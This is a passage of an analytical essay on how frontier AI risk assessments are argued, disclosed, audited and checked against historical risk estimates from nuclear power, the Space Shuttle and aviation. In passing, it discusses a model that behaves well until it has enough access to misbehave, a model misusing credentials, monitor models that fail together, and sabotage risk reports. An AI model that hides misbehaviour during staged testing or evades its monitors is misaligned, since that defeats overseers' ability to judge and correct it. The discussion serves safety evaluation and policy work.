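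These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the threshold depends on the proposed action. Price mostly defends taking the risk seriously, which imposes little burden, so even a small probability justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdensome restrictions. A government could, without contradiction, fund research into AI catastrophe on weak evidence and demand much stronger evidence before banning a technology.

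They would still disagree about how much harm a mistaken restriction does. Barrett and colleagues mention that stopping the development of frontier AI might delay a cure for cancer by many years. If so, a false alarm could also lead to deaths, and the harms from the two kinds of error would be less unequal than Price suggests. Price's example of the criminal courts can support his opponents. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because a wrongful conviction is so harmful, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say something similar about state coercion in general.

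If the possible harm is large enough, *C*/*H* becomes so small that almost any story about a disaster would justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts it as a reasonable worry in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that anyone has good grounds for those probabilities.

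Price also estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The AI equivalent of a flight is hard to identify. A limit of one in 10 million per conversation would allow far more total risk than the same limit per model release, since a popular model has millions of conversations a day.

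It may help to separate the burden of persuading people from the burden of producing evidence. People who disagree about what a government should do when the evidence is inconclusive can still agree that a developer should test its own model, because the developer can do so more cheaply than anyone else.

### Deploying in stages

A decision-maker can sometimes rely less heavily on an argument by making a smaller decision first. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues couldn't justify giving the AI agent to the whole company, so they limited it to the product development team and added monitoring, ways to take it offline, and changes to help the robots cope with harmful code. Even then, they asked only whether RobotCorp should invest in developing these controls and gathering evidence, leaving the decision about deployment for later.

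Stages make a claim checkable if people decide beforehand what they expect to see and what would make them stop. Suppose the hospital administrator wants to test the claim that Mythos 5.2 uses credentials it shouldn't in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions. By the surgeons' rule, about 3,000 independent sessions on the isolated copy without a violation would support the claim at 95% confidence. Damage from any violation would be confined to the copy. She could then let the model work on a few real but unimportant systems and count again, since it might behave differently there.

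The evidence from each stage also goes out of date. RobotCorp's case covers three months, and a new version of the model is not allowed to add code until the company has repeated its checks. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wanted a similar limit, because developers keep trying to make models more capable, and some of the abilities that would invalidate the case also make a model more useful. They asked for a statement of what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

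Stages help only if people notice failures in time and can undo them. Barrett and colleagues worry that an agent might do harm faster than its overseers can respond, and that faulty code might already be in robots that customers have bought. People monitoring a system may also miss a new kind of failure because they don't know what it looks like. Commercial pressure could stop a developer from going back a stage, even if it had clearly promised to.

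If a model waits to misbehave until it has enough access to succeed, its good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of how it will behave at the next. The administrator can reduce this problem by making the early stages look like the later ones, for example with fake patient records and fake credentials that seem valuable. A government considering a system that might escape human control could do the same in a sealed environment, but it would have to judge the argument for going further before taking any step it couldn't reverse.

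## How much of an assessment must be open, and to whom?

People can find flaws only in the parts of an assessment that they can see. A developer might publish only its conclusion, or it might also publish its reasoning, assumptions, results and test methods, let outsiders use the model, and say which of its staff disagreed and who stands to profit. Each of these additions helps outsiders catch different mistakes.

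### What an outsider can catch

In April 2025 OpenAI released its o3 model with a report on its safety tests. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. o3 scored 59%, the same as an earlier model, o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain that this tie was misleading because OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, is much harder because it asks for every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

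If OpenAI had published only a conclusion, such as "o3 is no better at virology than o1", outsiders could have compared it with what they already knew. A virologist who had used both models might have doubted it, but she couldn't have said where the mistake was. If OpenAI had also published its reasoning, she could have seen that the conclusion rested on a tie in one test. She would have needed the assumptions as well to ask whether that test was still hard enough to separate two good models. Reed and colleagues suspect that it was too easy.

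The results let her check whether a tie means anything. If two models each answer 100 independent questions and score near 59%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 questions it is about 4. (The margins are smaller if both models tend to miss the same questions.)

She also needs to know about any tests the developer ran but didn't publish. Say a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one safety test and a safe model has a 90% chance. If the developer ran a single test, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.8. If it ran five independent tests and would have published any pass, a dangerous model would pass at least one 97% of the time and a safe model almost always would, so a published pass multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

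OpenAI disclosed that it used the easier format, so someone who knew the test well could have suspected a problem from the methods alone, but finding out how much the format mattered required access to the models. Even with public access, an outsider can't easily tell what a model would do without safeguards, because released models usually have them switched on.

If anyone at OpenAI had thought the tie was an artefact of the format, publishing that view would have helped readers see what to check. Conflicts of interest suggest which mistakes are likely, though they don't reveal whether one was made. A developer benefits when a dangerous ability seems not to have grown. SecureBio had a smaller interest, since the retest made the version it had recommended look more useful.

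### Standards for reporting dangerous-capability tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for developers reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover the threat that a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how hard the testers tried to get the model to do its best (elicitation), the results, the comparison with human experts, and the interpretation. Under the interpretation criteria, which are the most unusual, a developer should say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements. The blogger thezvi wanted to know the first of these about Mythos 5.2 and the CB-2 threshold.

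A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet the standard if an independent third party sees the detail and publicly vouches for it. But the standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one developer on at least one test, and another eight were met only partly. No developer met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and saying what would have proved the conclusion wrong. These counts use the best result on each criterion across all the tests, and most individual tests did much worse. No test of Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than five of 19 applicable criteria, even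 counting partial passes.

Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. That is much more alarming than a modest improvement over the last Gemini. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model, so the new comparison overstates the model's performance relative to the experts on that test.

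The study is weak evidence of what developers do now. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The three researchers had also helped to write the standard. They used two analysts for most tests and invited the companies to object, but they accept that reasonable people might score some criteria differently. Their impression is that developers' reports have become more detailed over time.

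*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects published test results for language models and measures how completely people have reported them. These measurements could eventually show whether reporting is improving. The paper can't cover unpublished results, which probably differ systematically from the published ones.

### Navaie's code

A developer can report a test perfectly and still have chosen its analysis after seeing the results. Navaie's code of July 2026 therefore starts earlier, with the research behind a safety claim. Its eight principles ask researchers to

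- register their hypotheses in advance and release their code, data and models
- report every result, including failures, along with funding and conflicts of interest
- claim no more than the evidence supports
- get an independent team to try to break any major safety claim
- keep data and models in a stable, documented form that others can use
- publish the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail
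- maintain a list of what they don't know, with an estimate of the remaining risk
- say what decision-makers may and may not conclude from the work

The eighth principle in the paper's list is "epistemic hygiene", which mostly means labelling speculation and appointing devil's advocates, but the eighth in its scoring rubric is relevance to decisions.

The rubric scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it meets a stated threshold. Scorers who are unsure must choose the lower score. Exploratory work needs only to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Research used to justify releasing a model must follow all eight principles, unless there is a documented exception for hazardous information.

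Navaie doesn't ask researchers to publish everything. The code has a four-level disclosure ladder, which a virology test could use as follows.

| Level | What researchers release | For a virology test |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, test procedure and overall results | Everyone sees the questions and scores |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks | Everyone sees the questions with the pathogens' names removed |
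| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | Outside virologists see all the questions and rerun the test |
| L3: delayed release | The fact that they are withholding something and why, with the material to follow | Everyone learns that the test exists, and sees the questions once better safeguards are in place |

The levels are not strictly ordered from more open to less. Delayed release alone lets nobody check the work before the release, so controlled access is more useful for a decision due this month.

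Navaie has a committee decide what is too dangerous to publish. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the field. They record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction would help, which level of the ladder applies, and when they will reconsider. A public log lists the members and the kinds of material they withheld. Anyone can appeal, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the appeal must be new.

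This is much better than a developer simply calling something hazardous. One weakness is that lead researchers help decide what to withhold about their own work. Another is that a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, although it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk.

Navaie expects some people to comply with the code in form only, and proposes random spot checks and a lottery that selects important claims for independent verification. A lottery works best against people who make many unsupported claims. If it selects 10% of all claims, a team with one unsupported claim will probably escape, but a team with 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one of them checked.

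The evidence that research needs such a code is still thin. In a pilot, Navaie alone coded ten AI alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited independent verification of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share citing verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for coding mistakes. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, so searching for later replications would be a fairer test. The zero is still informative, because a paper could cite an outside audit done before publication. Navaie calls the pilot indicative, and a study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way.

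Navaie also tried the rubric on eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them and agreed with Navaie on 20 of 24 scores. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This agreement probably overstates the rubric's precision. Four of the eight principles had the same average score in every research area, so two people could agree on those by being equally strict, without noticing any difference between papers.

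The paper also says that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but its table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four areas. Independent verification may well have been rare even so, since a score of 1 requires only strong internal checks. Navaie claims only that the audit shows people can apply the rubric. Nobody has tested whether research that follows the code is more reliable.

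### The case against openness

Some details of an assessment are dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, for example, could help an attacker do the same. Redaction and controlled access remove much of this risk, but they also mean that fewer people can check the work.

Developers also have trade secrets. Navaie compares developers to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial protocols and side effects. The comparison is useful, but the line is harder to draw in AI. The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable, but they are also part of the evidence, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard.

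Publishing a test can ruin it, since later models may learn the answers in training. This is a good reason to keep most questions private, but not all. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from its report whether the questions required planning or only recall. Publishing one question would have helped a lot, and could have changed a later model's score by at most about 3 percentage points.

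The philosopher Stephen John makes a more general objection in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*. He uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest. Showing people how scientists work doesn't necessarily spread true beliefs, because someone who thinks good science is free of values may stop trusting a sound finding after learning that values influenced it. Similarly, a customer who thinks safe software never misbehaves might be put off by Anthropic's figure of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in its sandbox, and buy from a company that published nothing.

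*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. If so, the easiest way to gain trust would be to report only good news, lying if necessary. The paper recommends teaching people that science is fallible instead.

John is right that openness can reduce trust in people who deserve it. But his argument is strongest when the experts are right, and there is plenty of independent evidence that climate scientists are right about the main points. Nobody can yet tell which AI risk ratings are right, so hiding whatever might alarm people would protect the bad ratings along with the good ones. Openness can be worthwhile even if it lowers trust, provided it lowers trust in bad ratings more than in good ones.

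Other philosophers have criticized John's view of the public. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects it as a form of paternalism. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, argues that science journalism shows how weak John's arguments are. Alfred Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore argues that experts often distrust lay people too, and that an expert who decides what the public can cope with may be wrong.

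C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, is more concerned about what openness does to the experts. Many of their reasons make sense only to other experts, and some are trained intuitions they can't put into words. If they have to justify themselves to everyone else, they may invent a public reason and carry on as before, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill had warned. Nguyen thinks the effects can be worse than that, because experts may avoid any action they can't justify publicly, or start to pursue the public measure for its own sake. For example, the website Charity Navigator for years rated charities mainly by how little they spent on overheads, and some charities cut so many staff that they could no longer work properly.

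A tester who has read thousands of transcripts might feel uneasy about a model without being able to say why. Her company may ignore her if it can act only on reasons it can explain to the public. And if the public judges models by a single score, the company may start designing models to score well.

This matters more when the experts have a skill worth protecting. One of Nguyen's examples, a paediatrician who can see at a glance that a baby is ill, probably meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. Nobody meets them for AI catastrophes, so an unexplained overall rating deserves little deference, though a virologist's sense that a protocol wouldn't work in a real laboratory deserves more. Nguyen also accepts intrusive scrutiny when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect bias or corruption, as there is when a developer rates its own product. The argument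 also applies mainly to openness towards the public, so the uneasy tester could still show the transcripts to another tester, who might see what she means.

### When a few reviewers see everything

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including the inner workings of models, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The developer's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

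Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches today's best practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. So for now, a developer may have misled even a good auditor who gives a favourable verdict.

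The public has to know what the auditors could see and do. An auditor with only OpenAI's test results for o3 could have confirmed the 59% score and missed the problem, which rerunning both models in the harder format would have revealed. Auditors should therefore publish, along with their verdict, what access and time they had and anything they asked for but didn't get. They should also state when the verdict stops applying. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. The hospital administrator would need to know whether the auditors had examined the version of Mythos she is about to install.

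How the developer chose the auditors matters even if they are all honest. Suppose a risk report has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Each auditor would find such a flaw 80% of the time, independently of the others, and never reports one that isn't there. If the developer names one auditor in advance and that auditor finds no serious flaw, the chance that the report contains one falls to about 5%. If the developer instead quietly hires up to three auditors in turn and publishes the first clean verdict, the chance falls only to about 11%.

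A developer can shop for a favourable auditor only if it can keep unwelcome verdicts private. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, usually under contracts that the public never sees. They recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around. Announcing every audit when it begins would also help, because people could then draw their own conclusions if no verdict appeared. The public also has to know who had the final say over the text, because an announcement wouldn't help if the developer could rewrite the verdict.

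Payment can do as much damage as selection. If the single auditor hopes for more work from the developer and does not report half of the flaws she finds, her clean verdict lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 13%. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period for people moving between auditing and the industry. They also want audits to be paid for in ways that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of these researchers work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. This is the kind of interest they want auditors to disclose, though it is no reason to reject their proposals.

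Nguyen objects that all this only moves the problem up a level, since the public must now decide whether to trust the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular checks of competence, public registers, complaints procedures and published disciplinary decisions. These measures would help remove dishonest and unqualified auditors, but wouldn't show how often honest and qualified ones miss something.

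Nguyen thinks non-experts can safely judge experts where there is a "litmus test", a success that anyone can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. Planted faults could serve as a partial litmus test for auditors if a neutral body ran the tests and published how many faults each auditor found. People with no training in AI could then compare the scores.

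## What happened to accepted risk estimates in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation?

Planted faults are substitutes for real ones, but nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation have had real disasters, which we can compare with the risk estimates that experts had accepted beforehand.

### How the Reactor Safety Study put a number on meltdowns

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely American power reactors were to have a serious accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's safety experts, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years to produce the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

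American reactors had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and can release its radioactivity. By the surgeons' rule, that record ruled out only a core-melt rate above about 1.5% per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team therefore calculated the rate from the failures of smaller parts, for which there was more data.

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If several independent failures must all occur to disable the system, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would disable it, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

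Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and either of two pumps can then cool the core. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts this way once in 10 million years. But suppose one time in 1,000 a maintenance crew has left the valves on both pumps shut. The core then melts about 11 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who doesn't think of the maintenance error will leave it out of the estimate.

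The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of five, and expected most melts to hurt nobody outside the plant. They put the yearly chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American city. They conceded that nobody could prove they had thought of every accident, but considered it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

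### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The Commission praised the study when it published it. In 1977, after a congressman complained, it appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but rejected much of how Rasmussen's team had applied it. The reviewers thought regulators should use fault trees and event trees more, especially to compare different kinds of accident. The method had already identified a check valve problem as the largest source of meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and the industry had dealt with the problem.

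The reviewers couldn't tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the estimate too high, and had handled common-cause failures badly, which made it too low. But the reviewers were certain that the true uncertainty was much larger than stated. They found that the study had too little data and used some wrong statistical methods. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

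The reviewers did not object to expert judgement as such. They pointed out that racing odds match results remarkably well over the long run because the people who set them have so much experience. But nobody had any experience of core melts in commercial reactors. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the operating record alone could establish. The group printed his doubt beneath its summary, unlike the radiation geneticists of 1956, who hid their own doubts.

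Lewis and colleagues also explained why earlier criticism had achieved so little. The text was so obscure that outsiders could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. Serious objections had arrived along with many poor ones, and some of the Commission's staff had developed a "siege mentality". These staff were still defending a calculation about control rods that Lewis and colleagues considered indefensible.

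In January 1979 the Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any endorsement of the study's executive summary and calling the study's overall risk figure unreliable. The Commission kept the method and told its staff to send the Lewis review with every copy of the study.

Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators then cut back the emergency cooling. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were neglecting unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error, even though WASH-1400 had identified all three as important. The study had therefore ranked the dangers well, but the regulator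 had not done enough about them.

One accident is weak evidence about the estimate of one in 20,000. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimate and just within the stated factor of five. Two other ways of counting put the rate outside that factor. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the estimated rate. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 3,000 reactor-years, nearly seven times the estimate.

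None of these comparisons is quite fair, because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors. Roughly a hundred of those have run for about 40 years each, with one core melt. If the estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years were right, there would be an 18% chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, so the American record doesn't refute it.

The study's omissions are easier to see. Its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail left out the effect of poor control-room instruments. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that such studies had modelled. Counting only that accident gives a rate of one in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the original estimate. This comparison may make the study look more accurate than it was, because Fukushima's safety assessments wrongly assumed that its backup generators would fail independently.

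The industry's consultants did worse than the reviewers at predicting the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The claim about the error bars has held up much better than the claim about the average.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

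On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. The managers' estimate implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

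The higher figure came largely from counting past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below one in 100 but probably not to one in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

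The engineers didn't all agree on the risk from the main engines alone. NASA's own engineers estimated a failure in one flight in 300, the manufacturer's engineers estimated one in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated one or two in 100. An outsider who trusted engineers over managers would still have had to choose between estimates that differed a hundredfold.

Managers relied heavily on the safe return of earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, which the designers had never intended. In one case the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring had failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The crack shows that the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. He found similar reasoning about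 cracked turbine blades in the engines. The certification rule first required sample parts to run without trouble for twice the permitted time, then only for the permitted time. Eventually a crack counted as a failure only if the blade broke.

*Challenger* was destroyed on the 25th space shuttle flight. If the real risk had been one in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 8%. The earlier flights were therefore weak evidence that the risk was as low as one in 100, and practically no evidence that it was as low as one in 100,000.

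NASA also had estimates from formal risk analyses, but they disagreed. Benjamin and colleagues show one early estimate of one in 35 and another between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The agency gave these analyses little weight. "Statistics don't count for anything," said Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

The most direct dissent came the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold because the O-rings might not seal. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. With data from only a few flights, the engineers couldn't prove that the joint would fail. The managers had no proof that it would hold either, but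 in practice the burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait.

Feynman found a much better process elsewhere in the same programme. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated any error it found as serious. The group had found such errors only about six times. The software team and the booster managers worked for the same agency under the same schedule, so pressure from the agency and the schedule can't fully explain what happened to the boosters.

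NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 flights. If the risk of loss had been one in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At one in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers were still too optimistic. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early flights. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as one in 12, and a press report reproduced on collectSPACE gives one in 10 for the flights leading up to *Challenger*. Knowing how both shuttles were lost can easily make the losses look more predictable than they were, so Benjamin and colleagues excluded what the two accidents had taught. They found that a detailed analysis just before *Challenger* would have captured only about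 a fifth of the risk, which implies an estimate of about one in 50. Even that underestimate might have stopped people from treating the shuttle like an airliner.

NASA took probabilities seriously after the accident, but its estimates could still miss unknown dangers. A partial analysis in 1998 put the risk at one in 234. Around then NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's fuel tank, and more pieces broke off and hit the vehicle. In hindsight, this change raised the total risk by about 80%. Foam from the tank later punctured *Columbia*'s wing.

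### Why the one-in-a-billion target seems to work for airliners

Risk estimates should be harder to check for airliners than for nuclear plants or spacecraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the makers of each safety-critical system to show that it would fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, a target that Navaie traces to an FAA advisory circular. No test can run long enough to show this, so regulators test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities, assuming that backup parts fail independently.

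*The Aviation Paradox*, by the sociologist John Downer (2017), explains why this shouldn't work. An airliner has more engines than it needs, but a flock of birds can hit several at once, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. Engineers test running engines by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon, but experts have argued for years over the type, number and speed of the birds. When the estimated risk is one in a billion, even a small error in these choices could matter.

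Yet airliners do turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict, and unlike reactors, they are used for enough hours for people to check. Downer's explanation is that regulators don't really rely on the calculations. A new airliner is very similar to the last one, so regulators look at how the last one performed and ask whether the changes could make the new one less reliable. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials save fuel, manufacturers waited to use them until military aircraft had flown with them for decades.

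The industry has also learned from its crashes. Two Comet airliners broke up in 1954 because metal fatigue had started at the corners of their squarish windows. Pressure tests had failed to reveal the problem. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Lessons this specific remain useful only while designs stay much the same.

Downer's test case is Concorde, which had new wings, alloys and operating conditions. Regulators approved it, and it crashed once in about 50,000 flights. Downer's figures for ordinary airliners imply a risk to a passenger of about one in 10 million per flight. At that rate, the chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights would be about 0.5%, which suggests that Concorde was riskier than ordinary airliners, though one crash is a tiny sample.

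Benjamin and colleagues provide a separate check on the argument by estimating how far the real risk early in several rocket programmes exceeded the risk from known causes.

| Programme | Background | Early risk, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz | Soviet, developed under extreme time pressure | About 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before *Challenger* | New design | About 5 |
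| Atlas | American, developed under moderately strong time pressure | About 3 |
| Delta | Developed from the earlier Thor rocket | About 1 |

These estimates are rough and come from four programmes, but they fit Downer's view. Delta had few surprises because the problems had already shown up in Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

A stable design can also make regulators complacent. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update of a long-serving airliner, but it had new software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, Downer called such a simple and preventable error an anomaly with ominous implications in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Regulators can extrapolate from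 an earlier aircraft only if someone closely examines how the new one differs and the factory still builds it properly.

Reactors are too few and too varied for this approach. There were only about 400 in 2011, and after each disaster experts said that other plants were different. Downer points out that if those differences make a meltdown elsewhere irrelevant to a plant's safety, they also make other reactors' years without a meltdown irrelevant.

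### What the better judgements had in common

Outside review made the clearest difference. Lewis thanked the Commission for never trying to influence his group, which could call an official number unsound without losing anything. The software testers had some of the same freedom inside NASA, but the Thiokol engineers had to persuade their own managers, whose customer wanted to launch.

Publishing the methods behind an estimate helped somewhat. WASH-1400 was so hard to read that many critics couldn't check it, but reviewers who had a year to study it could still find that it had mishandled common-cause failures. Nobody could check in this way NASA's claim that the probability of shuttle mission success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Stating the uncertainty in WASH-1400 was also useful, even though the range was too narrow, because it gave reviewers a specific claim to criticise.

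Whether institutions acted on dissent probably mattered most. NASA had a specific warning about the O-rings and a risk estimate of one in 35, which was closer to the truth than any figure its managers believed, but it used neither. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission took three years to disown its study's risk estimate, but did so before the accident. It later asked for peer review of the study's successor because it considered the work's credibility to be of "critical importance".

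The Lewis review is the best evidence here that criticism can expose a bad estimate before a disaster does. It also shows how limited such criticism can be, since the reviewers knew the estimate was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

People study these cases because the outcomes became known, which makes the lessons drawn from them less reliable. Engineers who objected to a launch that then went well are mostly forgotten, unlike those who warned about *Challenger*, so it is hard to know how often a manager who gives way to dissent delays a flight unnecessarily. With three fields and four features of the process, it is also easy to find a pattern after the fact. Finally, each industry survived its disasters and could correct its estimates, so the cases can't show how well a community does when it never gets that chance.

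Frontier AI lacks most of what made the airliner estimates work. Fault trees need parts with known failure rates, and engineers can't divide a neural network into such parts. They can draw a tree of the safeguards around a model, but if one language model monitors another with similar training, both may miss the same problem and fail together, like the two pumps with shut valves. The table of rockets suggests that a new design built in a hurry probably has many unknown dangers. Applying a multiplier from that table to AI would still be wrong, especially when the developer's estimate is only the word "low".

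AI accumulates experience quickly, since millions of people can use a model within days. But Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, and a small change in training can alter behaviour in ways nobody intended, much as the new foam process did. If the hospital administrator collects 3,000 clean sessions with Mythos 5.2, she can't count them as evidence about the next version unless someone shows her what changed and why it doesn't matter.

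## Who checks frontier AI developers' risk assessments now, and how have those held up?

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its own models might work against people, along with two reviews of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" and described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might take on later. Two other Anthropic employees wrote one of the reviews. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the other, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic showed METR drafts both with and without redactions.

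By December 2026 METR had reviewed four more reports or chapters from Anthropic, and six METR staff had desks at Anthropic. One rating that METR followed for most of the year shows what such reviews can do.

### The rating for automated research

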